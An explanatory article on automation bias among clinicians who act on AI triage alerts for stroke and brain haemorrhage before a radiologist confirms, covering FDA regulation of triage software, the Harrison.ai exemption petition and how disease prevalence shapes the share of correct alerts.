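# Automation bias when clinicians act on AI triage alerts before a specialist confirms the diagnosis

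## Triage alerts and automation bias

A triage alert is a software notification that a medical examination may show an urgent finding and should be reviewed first. Hospitals use these alerts for emergencies in which delay can destroy brain tissue or kill, such as blocked brain arteries and bleeding inside the skull. The software analyses a scan within minutes, so its alert often reaches clinicians before a radiologist has read the images. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It matters here because clinicians have to decide how much to do in response to an early alert that may be wrong.

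### From the scanner to the radiologist's report

Suppose an ambulance brings in a 70-year-old woman who cannot speak or move her right arm. The emergency doctor suspects a large vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage of a major brain artery. If so, she may need a thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter up to the clot and pulls the clot out. She goes straight to the scanner for a plain CT to check for bleeding, then a CT angiogram, in which injected contrast makes the arteries visible.

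*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes four Houston stroke centres that installed this software in 2021 and 2022. The scanner automatically sent the angiogram to a cloud server, where an algorithm checked it for an occlusion. Sending and analysing the scan took less than five minutes on average. The result arrived as a push notification in a phone app that the hospitals required the clinical team to install. The team could also use the app to view the images and message each other. In many cases the alert came before anyone could view the angiogram in the hospital's image archive.

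The confirming reading, in which a radiologist or other specialist establishes or rejects the finding, takes longer. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, Soun, Zolyan and colleagues (2023) timed it at the University of California, Irvine stroke centre, from when the radiologist had the images to when the clinicians had a written report or a spoken result. The mean was 31 minutes before the hospital installed software to detect large vessel occlusions and 22 minutes afterwards. The standard deviation with the software was 35 minutes, so some patients waited much longer than the mean. For scans that showed an occlusion, the mean with the software was 12 minutes.

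Given the Houston figure of under five minutes, this means the alert arrives about 7 to 17 minutes before the confirming reading. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from two hospital systems that started timing at slightly different points. Until the confirming reading, the alert can be the only interpretation of the scan anyone has.

At UC Irvine, the stroke team goes with the patient to the scanner and often reads the images there before the AI alert arrives, so the alert is then a second opinion. Clinicians are more likely to have only the alert to go on at first when no stroke specialist is at the scanner, as in a small hospital that relies on a neurologist by video link.

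Several people may act between the AI alert and the specialist's confirmation. The emergency doctor can call the stroke team. The stroke neurologist can call in the neurointerventionalist (the specialist who performs the thrombectomy) and the nurses, anaesthetist and technologists who prepare the catheter suite. *CODE STROKE ALERT*, a 2019 description of a messaging platform without AI, lists the stroke team's options once it has the imaging findings: thrombectomy, an intravenous clot-dissolving drug, or no intervention. The team chooses after talking to the radiologist on that platform. An automated alert lets preparations start before that conversation.

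At a hospital that cannot perform thrombectomies, the main decision is whether to transfer the patient. *CATalyze-AI*, published in July 2026, followed two such hospitals as they adopted LVO software. Remote vascular neurologists still made the final decision on every transfer.

A wrong alert can affect some of these actions more than others. At UC Irvine, with the software in place, treated patients reached the scanner a median of 13 minutes after arrival and had the thrombectomy puncture at 101 minutes. That left nearly an hour and a half between the scan and the puncture, and the radiologist's report would normally have arrived long before the puncture. So clinicians usually make calls and prepare on the alert alone, but have the report before they start the procedure. For transfers, by contrast, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that doctors usually decide on thrombectomy before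 the patient leaves the first hospital, and that the patient then goes directly to the catheter suite without a new scan. The first hospital's radiologist may still catch a mistake during the ambulance ride, but there is usually no repeat scan that could reveal it.

### The errors clinicians can make

In *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) describe the bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation. This tendency produces two kinds of error.

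A commission error is acting on automated output that is wrong. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Software that prints a diagnosis is closer to a diagnostic aid, which marks or characterises findings for a clinician making a diagnosis. Regulators clear triage-only tools only to reorder the queue and notify people. Most of the evidence on automation bias in medicine comes from tools that inform the decision itself, so it may not fully apply to triage-only tools.

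An omission error occurs when a clinician misses a finding because the software did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without prompts from an AI diagnostic aid. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI.

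With triage alerts, the equivalent mistake is to assume that a scan is normal because no alert arrived. The UC Irvine software checks for blockages only in the part of the internal carotid artery inside the skull and in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. It does not check the basilar artery, at the back of the brain, so the lack of an alert is not evidence against a clot there, even when the software works as designed.

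Clinicians can also err through under-reliance, which means disregarding correct automated output, often after many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley, in an early paper on the human use of automation, treated disuse as a separate problem from misuse, their word for over-reliance. At UC Irvine, only about half of the alerts were correct, and the false ones most often came from arteries that were narrowed but not blocked. Soun and colleagues warn that this could lead to alert fatigue. For example, a neurologist who has opened several such alerts in a row and found no occlusion might leave the next one unopened when the patient does have one.

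Direct evidence of this is harder to find. The closest result in Sánchez's review comes from a trial of a language model, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written cases, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial's investigators proposed that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test that explanation.

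### Origins in aviation research

The idea of automation bias came from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace dials, and described the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of a vigilant search for information. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also gave attention a central role, because people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Those conditions are fairly similar to a stroke call, though the studies did not involve treating patients.

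### How to measure over-reliance

A clinician who errs after a wrong alert might have misread the same scan without it. To isolate the software's influence, researchers take clinicians' error rate with AI on cases where the AI is wrong and subtract the same clinicians' error rate on those cases without AI.

The logic comes from the aviation research. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had a monitoring aid that prompted them about events on their instruments, and half had no aid. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Since both groups faced the same events, ordinary inattention cannot explain the difference.

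Skitka compared two groups of different people, whereas in the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, each reader worked both with and without the AI, in sessions separated by an interval. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' error rate rose from 29% without the AI to 61% with it, an over-reliance effect of about 32 percentage points. With ten readers and a set of cases deliberately enriched with AI errors, the experiment is decent evidence that the effect exists but poor evidence of its size in a working clinic. Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, classes the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

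Many discussions compare cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. This comparison is weaker because scans that the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people to read. In the following invented example, one clinician reads 200 scans twice, once without AI and once with it.

| Invented scans | Errors without AI | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 180 scans on which the AI is right | 18 (10%) | 9 (5%) |
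| 20 scans on which the AI is wrong | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) |

Wrong output raised the clinician's error rate by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40% on the same 20 scans. Comparing only the rates in the right-hand column would overstate this effect as 35 points, the difference between 5% with correct output and 40% with wrong output. Of the remaining 25 points, 20 arise because those 20 scans were harder even without AI, and 5 because correct output helped on the other 180. If the clinician had made 8 errors on the hard scans without AI, over-reliance would have been zero, but the right-hand column would be the same.

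This matters for the best-known result in the field, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez credits the study with strong internal validity because it compared readers with themselves. But in the design he describes, every mammogram carried a suggestion, so each reader's results with right and wrong suggestions came from different mammograms. Differences in difficulty probably don't explain all of the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers, but they could explain some of it, and there is no way to tell how much without unaided readings of the same mammograms.

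In the invented table, the clinician over-relies on the AI but still makes fewer errors with it, 17 in total compared with 24 without it. Skitka's students show the same pattern. Those with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with medical students, found that correct software warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no warnings, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Whether a tool helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong, and clinicians can over-rely on a tool even when it helps them overall.

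The subtraction also doesn't prove that people are deferring to the machine in particular. Sánchez cites an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. Automation bias, as researchers measure it, may largely be the ordinary habit of taking advice when uncertain. The distinction makes little difference to the patient, but it matters to anyone who hopes to fix the problem by making clinicians more suspicious of computers.

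### Acting before confirmation

Acting on an alert before the radiologist has reported is automation bias only if the action doesn't fit the strength of the evidence at the time. Early alerts are meant to let people start sooner, and a team that always waited for the report would gain little from them.

Suppose the alert for the woman with the paralysed arm is false, and her artery is narrowed rather than blocked, as in the typical UC Irvine false alarm. The neurologist opens the images on her phone, sees a possible occlusion that matches the symptoms, and calls in the thrombectomy team. Ten minutes later the radiologist reports a narrowing and the team stands down. The neurologist had checked the alert against the scan and the symptoms, so her call was a mistake only in hindsight. Another doctor gets the same false alert for a patient with mild dizziness and requests a transfer without opening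 the scan. This second case is much closer to what the aviation researchers had in mind. Skitka defines a commission error as following an automated directive instead of checking it against other information, or despite contrary signs.

Researchers can also observe checking. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi recorded how much of the available information people viewed while prescribing, and found that people verified less when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, less verification was associated with more errors.

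Clinicians should also consider how hard each action is to undo. A phone call to the catheter team takes a minute to cancel, turning back an ambulance between hospitals is harder, and an arterial puncture cannot be undone. The same alert can therefore justify the call but fall well short of justifying the puncture.

For a triage alert, the comparison of errors with and without the alert has to include clinicians' actions as well as their readings. After a false alert, this means asking whether the neurologist would have called the team for that patient anyway. She probably would have for a woman who cannot speak or move her arm, in which case the alert added nothing to the error, but she probably would not have for the dizzy patient, in which case the alert contributed to it.

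## How triage-only tools differ from tools that inform diagnosis

A doctor who requests a transfer on the strength of an alert alone, without opening the scan, is using the software in a way that US regulators never cleared. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts imaging software by intended use, meaning the purpose for which the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer of a diagnostic aid has to show that clinicians read better with it, while the manufacturer of a triage-only tool does not. (Europe has its own device rules, along with the EU AI Act.)

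### The four US classes

All four types of software belong to class II, the FDA's middle tier of risk, and each has its own "special controls" that manufacturers must meet. Manufacturers usually bring these products to market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The table summarises the current rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. "Standalone" accuracy is the accuracy of the software by itself.

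| Class and rule | What the software may show | To whom | What the manufacturer must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADt, triage and notification (21 CFR 892.2080) | That a scan may need urgent review, with no mark on the original image | A designated list of clinicians | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review, and standalone accuracy |
| CADe, detection (892.2070) | Marks on parts of an image that may be abnormal | Clinicians interpreting the image | Improved reader performance, using standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable" |
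| CADx, diagnosis (892.2060) | How suspicious an identified lesion looks | The clinician making the diagnosis | Improved reader performance, and standalone accuracy |
| CADe/x, detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | The presence, location and characteristics of a finding | The clinician making diagnostic and treatment decisions | Improved detection or diagnosis by readers who match the intended users in training and experience, and standalone accuracy |

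The CADx rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, applies only to possible cancers, such as a mass on a mammogram, so the class is narrower than its name suggests. The combined class was the last of these classes to enter the regulations. The FDA added it in June 2025 with its *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025), although the classification had applied since May 2018.

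The CADt rule places three limits on triage software, each of which affects how much harm a wrong output can do. The software may not direct attention to a location in the original image, so it cannot draw a radiologist's eye to the wrong spot. It may not remove a scan from the reading queue, so a radiologist still reads the scans it fails to flag. It must also run in parallel with the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases". These limits give the final diagnosis a fair amount of protection but have much less effect on what clinicians do before it is made.

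### What the clearance evidence covers

The rules for CADe, CADx and CADe/x all require proof that readers do better with the software, but the CADt rule does not. For CADe and CADe/x, the regulation lists a reader study as only one of several possible tests, but improvement is hard to show without one. Manufacturers treat such studies as the norm, since some have asked the FDA to stop expecting them.

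CuraRad-ICH is a triage tool that looks for intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), or bleeding inside the skull, on CT scans without contrast. In its 2020 clearance summary, reproduced by a regulatory consultancy as Innolitics' *CuraRad-ICH*, the manufacturer CuraCloud reports running the software on 388 past scans from 296 US imaging facilities. The software caught 90.6% of the bleeds and correctly raised no alert on 93.1% of the scans without one, which means it missed about 20 bleeds and gave about 12 false alerts.

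CuraCloud also reports an average processing time of 43 seconds. This measures how long the software runs, not how soon anyone opens the scan, which is the rule's example of effective triage. The company reports no test in which clinicians worked with and without the alerts, so the summary doesn't show how a radiologist would have responded to the 12 false alerts.

The evidence was similar for the first product in the class, Viz.ai's ContaCT, which flags suspected large vessel occlusions. The FDA authorised it in February 2018. According to the FDA's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, Viz.ai tested the software on 300 angiograms, half of which showed an occlusion. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity (the share of scans without an occlusion that the software correctly passed) was 89.6%, so the software missed about 18 occlusions and raised about 16 false alerts. For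 44 occlusions that the software had caught, Viz.ai then compared how long it took to notify a specialist. The mean was about 7 minutes with the software and 59 minutes in the hospitals' own records, a saving that comes entirely from correct alerts.

According to the decision summary, the FDA expected a specialist who received a false alert to preview the images, check them on a diagnostic screen and then disregard the case. The FDA described this as a "small amount of disruption to the specialist's time" that does not affect the patient. If the software missed an occlusion, the FDA expected the normal workflow to find it anyway.

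Both expectations assume that automation bias doesn't occur. If specialists always check false alerts and then dismiss them, they make no commission errors, and if hospitals read every unflagged scan as promptly and carefully as before, they make no omission errors. The FDA may well be right about most cases, but the CADt rule doesn't require manufacturers to check, so a triage tool can go on sale without anyone having tested how people respond when it is wrong.

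Later products cleared through the 510(k) route can rest on the same assumption about how clinicians respond, because they are compared with earlier products. CuraCloud compared its tool with an earlier haemorrhage tool, Accipiolx, and described the accuracy of the two algorithms as the core question. If nobody tested how clinicians responded to the earlier tool, comparing accuracy leaves their response to the later one untested too.

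There is a reasonable case for requiring less evidence for triage tools if an alert only moves a scan up the queue, because the radiologist still has to read the scan from scratch. A false alert then takes up a few minutes and causes some delay for patients further down, and a reader study would have little to measure. The FDA regulates CuraRad-ICH and ContaCT under the same rule, but only CuraRad-ICH fits this description fairly well. It sends a yes or no to the radiologist's workstation, with no preview image. ContaCT sends its alert to the phone of a neurovascular specialist, who may start acting before any radiologist has read the scan.

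A direct test of phone-alert tools would not be very hard to design. Researchers could show stroke specialists the same patients with and without a false alert, then record how often the specialists would call in the thrombectomy team or request a transfer.

Reader studies can also miss over-reliance. The rules for diagnostic aids require readers to perform better overall with the tool, which they can do even if it leads them to make some errors they would otherwise have avoided. The clinician in the earlier invented example made fewer errors overall with AI, so the tool would look successful despite the over-reliance. A reader study usually contains the data needed to calculate this effect, but the rules don't require manufacturers to break results down by whether the software was right, as they do for factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment.

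### What a phone alert conveys

ContaCT notifies the specialist when it identifies a suspected occlusion and recommends reviewing the images. Officially, this notification is not a diagnosis. The app shows a compressed copy of the scan "for informational purposes only". Before making decisions about care, the specialist is supposed to view the full images on a diagnostic screen and talk to the treating physician.

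In practice, the alert on the specialist's phone links a specific patient to a specific disease. The specialist can also scroll through the scan in the app, zoom in and adjust the contrast, which is enough to form an opinion.

For large vessel occlusions, a specialist can often infer the approximate location from the alert, even though the software marks nothing on the images. Viz.ai's software checks only the end of the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. If a patient cannot speak or move her right arm, her symptoms point to the left side of her brain, so a specialist who knows what the software checks can locate the suspected clot to within a few centimetres. The ban on marking images probably matters more for haemorrhage, since a small bleed could be almost anywhere inside the skull.

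The instruction to use a diagnostic screen is hardest to follow when the alert is most useful. The full images may not be available yet, as was often the case in Houston. A specialist at home at 3 a.m. may have only the phone image for several minutes, which is the time the software is meant to save.

The FDA's wording is not entirely consistent on whether triage tools inform diagnosis. The agency tells hospitals that these tools provide no diagnostic information, but its *Product Classification* database entry for the class defines them as an aid to the triage of "time sensitive patient detection and diagnosis".

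FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the order that wrote the CADt rule into the regulations, listed five risks to health. One was that clinicians would use the output "for primary interpretation or as an adjunct for diagnosis". Another was that an alert for one patient would push other patients' scans down the queue. The FDA's remedy for all five combined testing and labelling. Since the required tests measure accuracy and speed, the label is the main safeguard against diagnostic use.

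### The FDA's letter to hospitals

By 2022 the FDA had reason to think that the label was not enough. On April 11 it sent health care providers a letter about triage software for large vessel occlusions, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The agency wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software was for, and that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It did not describe any cases or say how many there were, so the letter reflects the agency's concern about misuse but is weak evidence of how common misuse was.

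Some of the FDA's recommendations concern commission errors. Providers should never substitute an alert for an imaging physician's interpretation or rely on the software for any diagnostic decision. Other recommendations concern omission errors. A scan without an alert may still show an occlusion, and providers should find out which arteries the product was designed and tested to check, asking the manufacturer if necessary. The FDA also reminded hospitals that an imaging physician still has to read every unflagged scan, and that the software can improve workflow when used as intended.

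On July 26, 2023, the FDA added a reference to a study by Kunst and colleagues on how these products perform in practice, but did not change the recommendations.

The letter treats misuse mainly as a lack of knowledge, which is only part of the problem. A neurologist who knows that an alert is not a diagnosis can still see a blockage in an ambiguous artery because of the alert. Based on the aviation research, a reminder is unlikely to prevent that, but it should work better against misunderstandings, such as the belief that the software checks every artery in the brain.

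Six months after the letter, Viz.ai addressed that misunderstanding by asking the FDA to clear a change to the indications for use of ContaCT, by then renamed Viz LVO. The submission in Innolitics' *Viz LVO ContaCT* shows that the indications now named the two arterial segments the software analyses, and that the app displayed the algorithm's limitations. Viz.ai did not link the change to the letter, although the FDA had written that it was working with manufacturers to inform providers about the software's design. The FDA cleared the new version in 22 days without any performance data. Viz.ai's tests confirmed that the new text appeared on the screen, but not that anyone would read it in an emergency or act differently because of it.

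### The January 2026 guidance on decision support

Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift.

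Triage tools that read scans do not qualify for the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress limited it to software that does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image. Because this condition is in the statute, the FDA could not waive it by rewriting its guidance. A tool that analyses CT angiograms therefore remains a device, however the FDA treats other kinds of alert.

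Two of the guidance's conditions for exemption still help show how the FDA views automation bias. Criterion 3 requires the software to support a professional's decision or offer recommendations rather than direct what the professional does. Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed criterion 3.

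Legal commentators disagree about whether the FDA still holds that position. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA is retreating from its use of both automation bias and time pressure as factors. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says software for time-critical decisions is still a regulated device.

A more detailed account in the National Law Review mostly reconciles them. The FDA deleted most of the time-critical language from criterion 3 but left at least one sentence, possibly by oversight. It also added to criterion 4 that it will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* interprets the change the same way and links it to the FDA's concern that clinicians are more prone to automation bias when they have too little time to consider other information. On this reading, urgency no longer automatically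 rules out the exemption, but it still counts against it. The details could have changed again, because a January 29 revision replaced the January 6 version (Chen, 2026, *FDA Clinical Decision Support CDS Guide*).

When the FDA decides whether decision support software needs regulating, it treats time pressure as a reason to doubt that clinicians will check the output properly. That concern applies at least as well to stroke alerts as to the software that the guidance covers. But the CADt rule for triage tools doesn't require manufacturers to show that clinicians working under time pressure check the output properly.

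### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a company that sells radiology AI, asked the FDA to waive premarket review for some products in all four classes. Under the terms described in the Federal Register notice (2025), a manufacturer with a clearance in any of the three diagnostic classes could release more products in all three without a new 510(k). To do the same with a new triage tool, it would need an earlier triage clearance. The manufacturer would also have to monitor its products after sale and meet new transparency and training requirements. The special controls would still apply, but the FDA would no longer check the evidence before these products reached hospitals.

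Harrison.ai mainly argued that slow regulation harms patients. In its later blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and argues that American hospitals lack tools already in routine use elsewhere, including software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once. Harrison.ai presented the added monitoring and training as a replacement for repeated premarket reviews.

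The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. One reason the agency gave was that a company's success with one product does not show that it can develop the next one properly. Over several years, the FDA had put every submission under one diagnostic product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of those companies already had a clearance.

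Another of the FDA's reasons bears directly on automation bias. The petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a product less safe or effective, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the software was right until after its output has led to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for example, a physician often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. This objection is weaker for stroke alerts, because the radiologist's report usually settles whether the alert was right within an hour, but by then the hospital may already have sent the patient to another city.

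The FDA suggested that manufacturers instead use predetermined change control plans, which let a company specify future updates in advance and then make them without a new submission. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not solve the main problem. It also disagreed with the FDA about the submissions on hold, arguing that if every applicant falls short, the FDA should reconsider its requirements.

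The company also endorsed a proposal from the public comments to accept standalone accuracy as the main evidence for diagnostic aids, in place of studies in which several clinicians read the same cases. It argued that clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations", but research on automation bias casts doubt on whether they do. Under the proposal, the FDA would clear diagnostic aids on much the same evidence as triage tools, and clinicians' response to wrong output could go untested for both.

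In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology passed on members' fears that an exemption would shift the work of checking software onto hospitals, which would not be paid for it, and onto small practices with few resources. But the College did not reject the exemption outright. It suggested that the FDA could rely on standalone accuracy instead of improved reader performance if it restricted exempted products to users qualified to interpret images on their own.

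The evidence does not support that much confidence in expertise. The breast-screening readers in Sánchez's review were qualified to read mammograms on their own but still over-relied on the AI. The argument is even weaker for triage alerts, because many recipients are emergency doctors and others who do not interpret scans for a living. The College complained that some labels do not distinguish physicians with the right training from other staff who handle the software's output, and warned that this can change the product's risks in practice.

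## How likely an alert is to be right, and when acting on it early is justified

A doctor who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is that the patient has the condition. This depends on how common the condition is among the patients the hospital scans as well as on the software's accuracy, so the doctor can't work it out from the accuracy figures in a clearance summary alone. The same software's alerts can be right nine times in ten in one group of patients and less than half the time in another.

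### From accuracy to probability

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged. To calculate either, researchers must already know which patients have the condition, whereas the doctor knows only whether there was an alert. If there was, she needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. If there wasn't, she needs the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition.

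Bayes' rule gives both values from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of all patients who get a correct alert divided by the share who get any alert.

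Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, evaluated CINA v1.0, a haemorrhage triage tool from the French company Avicenna.AI. The evaluation ran from January 2023 to February 2024, without industry funding, in a US Department of Veterans Affairs service whose radiologists read urgent scans remotely. The tool's sensitivity was 75.6% and its specificity 92.1%, and the prevalence of haemorrhage was 2.7%. The table applies those accuracy figures to 10,000 scans, first at the observed 2.7% prevalence and then at an assumed 30%.

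| Per 10,000 scans | Prevalence 2.7% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 270 | 3,000 |
| Correct alerts | 204 | 2,268 |
| Missed bleeds | 66 | 732 |
| False alerts | 769 | 553 |
| Scans correctly left unflagged | 8,961 | 6,447 |
| PPV | 21% | 80% |
| Unflagged patients who have a bleed | 0.7% | 10% |

In the Veterans Affairs service, about one alert in five was right. The software wrongly flagged only 8% of the scans without a bleed, but those scans were so common that false alerts far outnumbered correct ones. When 30% of patients have a bleed, four alerts in five are right, but the lack of an alert is much less reassuring because one unflagged patient in ten is bleeding.

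A prevalence of 30% is realistic for some patients. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a 2025 study of 682 trauma patients, 38.4% of those with major trauma had a bleed, compared with 9.6% of those with minor trauma. At the accuracy Del Gaizo and colleagues measured, an alert would be right about 86% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second. A doctor who treats both groups should therefore give more weight to alerts for patients with major trauma.

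These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, which is only roughly true. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, a 2026 study of 2,153 emergency scans, found a sensitivity of 80.6% when doctors ordered the scan to look for a haemorrhage and 94.1% when they ordered it to look for a stroke caused by a blockage.

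Del Gaizo and colleagues' accuracy figures for the Veterans Affairs service also exclude 3,383 of 61,704 scans (5.5%) for which the software returned an error. A clinician who treats the absence of an alert as a negative result would also be wrong about any bleeds in those scans. If bleeds were as common in them as in the rest, the software flagged about 71% of all bleeds rather than 76%.

### Haemorrhage software in other hospitals

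Hospitals where bleeds are more common have reported a higher share of correct alerts. In the 2026 comparison with residents, the AI had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 94.4%, and 73.2% of its alerts were correct, which implies that about 15% of the scans showed a bleed. The residents, who are radiologists in training, did better on every measure, and 97.6% of the bleeds they reported were real. If a resident can look at the scan within a few minutes, her opinion is a much better basis for acting than the alert.

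A tool with high sensitivity can still raise many false alerts. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, a 2023 study, tested software built into the scanner of a trauma emergency department. The software caught 51 of 52 bleeds but also raised 39 false alerts, so only 56.7% of its alerts were right.

*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports a PPV of 50% to 61% for unselected emergency patients. It concludes that treatment cannot be based on the software's output alone, and that false alerts are manageable because they only make a radiologist read the scan sooner. The conclusion about false alerts, like the case for requiring less evidence from triage tools, holds only if a radiologist is the first to respond.

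The confirming reading can also be wrong. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, a 2021 study of 4,946 scans, the software missed 33 of 267 known bleeds and the radiologists' reports missed 29. The software had flagged all 29, so a clinician who always dismissed an alert as soon as the report disagreed would sometimes dismiss a correct one. The count excludes any bleeds that both missed.

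### Large vessel occlusions, by setting

*Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that tried software for detecting large vessel occlusion (LVO) in its emergency department in September 2021. Of 48 patients who had a CT angiogram, two had an occlusion. The software flagged both, along with about four patients who didn't have one, so its positive predictive value (PPV) was 33%. The manufacturer had reported a PPV of 95% to 98%, but 45% to 62% of patients in those test populations had an occlusion, compared with 4% at the hospital. The radiologists concluded that the software was inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it.

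Scaringi and colleagues think the radiologists misjudged the tool, and recommend giving users figures calculated for the prevalence at their own hospital. This is sensible advice, although two occlusions are far too few to show that the software was as sensitive as advertised. Whether a PPV of 33% is good enough also depends on what people do when an alert arrives.

*Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection* (Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 87 groups of patients with suspected stroke, shows more clearly how much prevalence varies. The median prevalence of LVO was 84% among patients in whom stroke specialists suspected it strongly enough to consider sending them straight to the catheter suite. It was 35% among patients with a high score on an ambulance stroke scale, 19% among all suspected strokes in hospital and 14% among all suspected strokes before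 hospital.

The reviewers then estimated how eight commercial products would perform at these prevalence levels. In the 84% group, between one alert in 43 and one in 142 would be false, depending on the product. In the two groups with the lowest prevalence, between one in six and more than one in two would be false. These estimates are based on published accuracy figures, so if those figures overstate accuracy, the estimates understate the share of false alerts.

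Tsuji, Ishii and colleagues (2026) observed the same effect directly in *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*. Their research model is designed to detect a clot that shows up as a bright artery on a plain CT, so its alert could arrive before an angiogram. They tested it on patients from five specialist stroke centres in Japan, 66% of whom had an occlusion, and on 226 consecutive patients at a single centre, 15.5% of whom did. The PPV was 92.0% in the first group and 44.1% in the second, although sensitivity was nearly the same (76.2% and 74.3%) and specificity only slightly lower (87.0% and 82.7%). Among patients without an alert, 35% in the first group had an occlusion, compared with 5% in the second.

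The PPV of 92% depends partly on the mix of patients in the first group. The researchers assembled that group from 105 patients with confirmed occlusions and 54 controls, in proportions meant to resemble those at a specialist centre. With twice as many similar controls, the PPV would have been about 85%. The consecutive patients better indicate what a hospital would see, though they came from one centre.

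### Differences between products and arteries

An alert's chance of being right depends on specificity as well as prevalence, and even a small difference in specificity matters a lot when most patients don't have the condition. In *Viz LVO versus Rapid LVO in detection of large vessel occlusion*, Delora, Hadjialiakbari and colleagues ran two triage products on the same 360 patients in 2022 and 2023. Of these patients, 47 had an occlusion. Both products had a sensitivity of 87%, but Viz LVO had a specificity of 96% and a PPV of 75%, compared with 85% and 46% for Rapid LVO. The hospital company behind the study owns a minority stake in Viz.ai, which also pays one of the investigators as a consultant.

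The pooled results show a smaller gap in the same direction. In *Catch More or Call Fewer?*, a conference abstract combining 18 studies, Javed, Almasri and colleagues report a PPV of 65% for Viz.ai and 57% for Rapid AI. Rapid AI detected more of the occlusions, 85% compared with 75% for Viz.ai.

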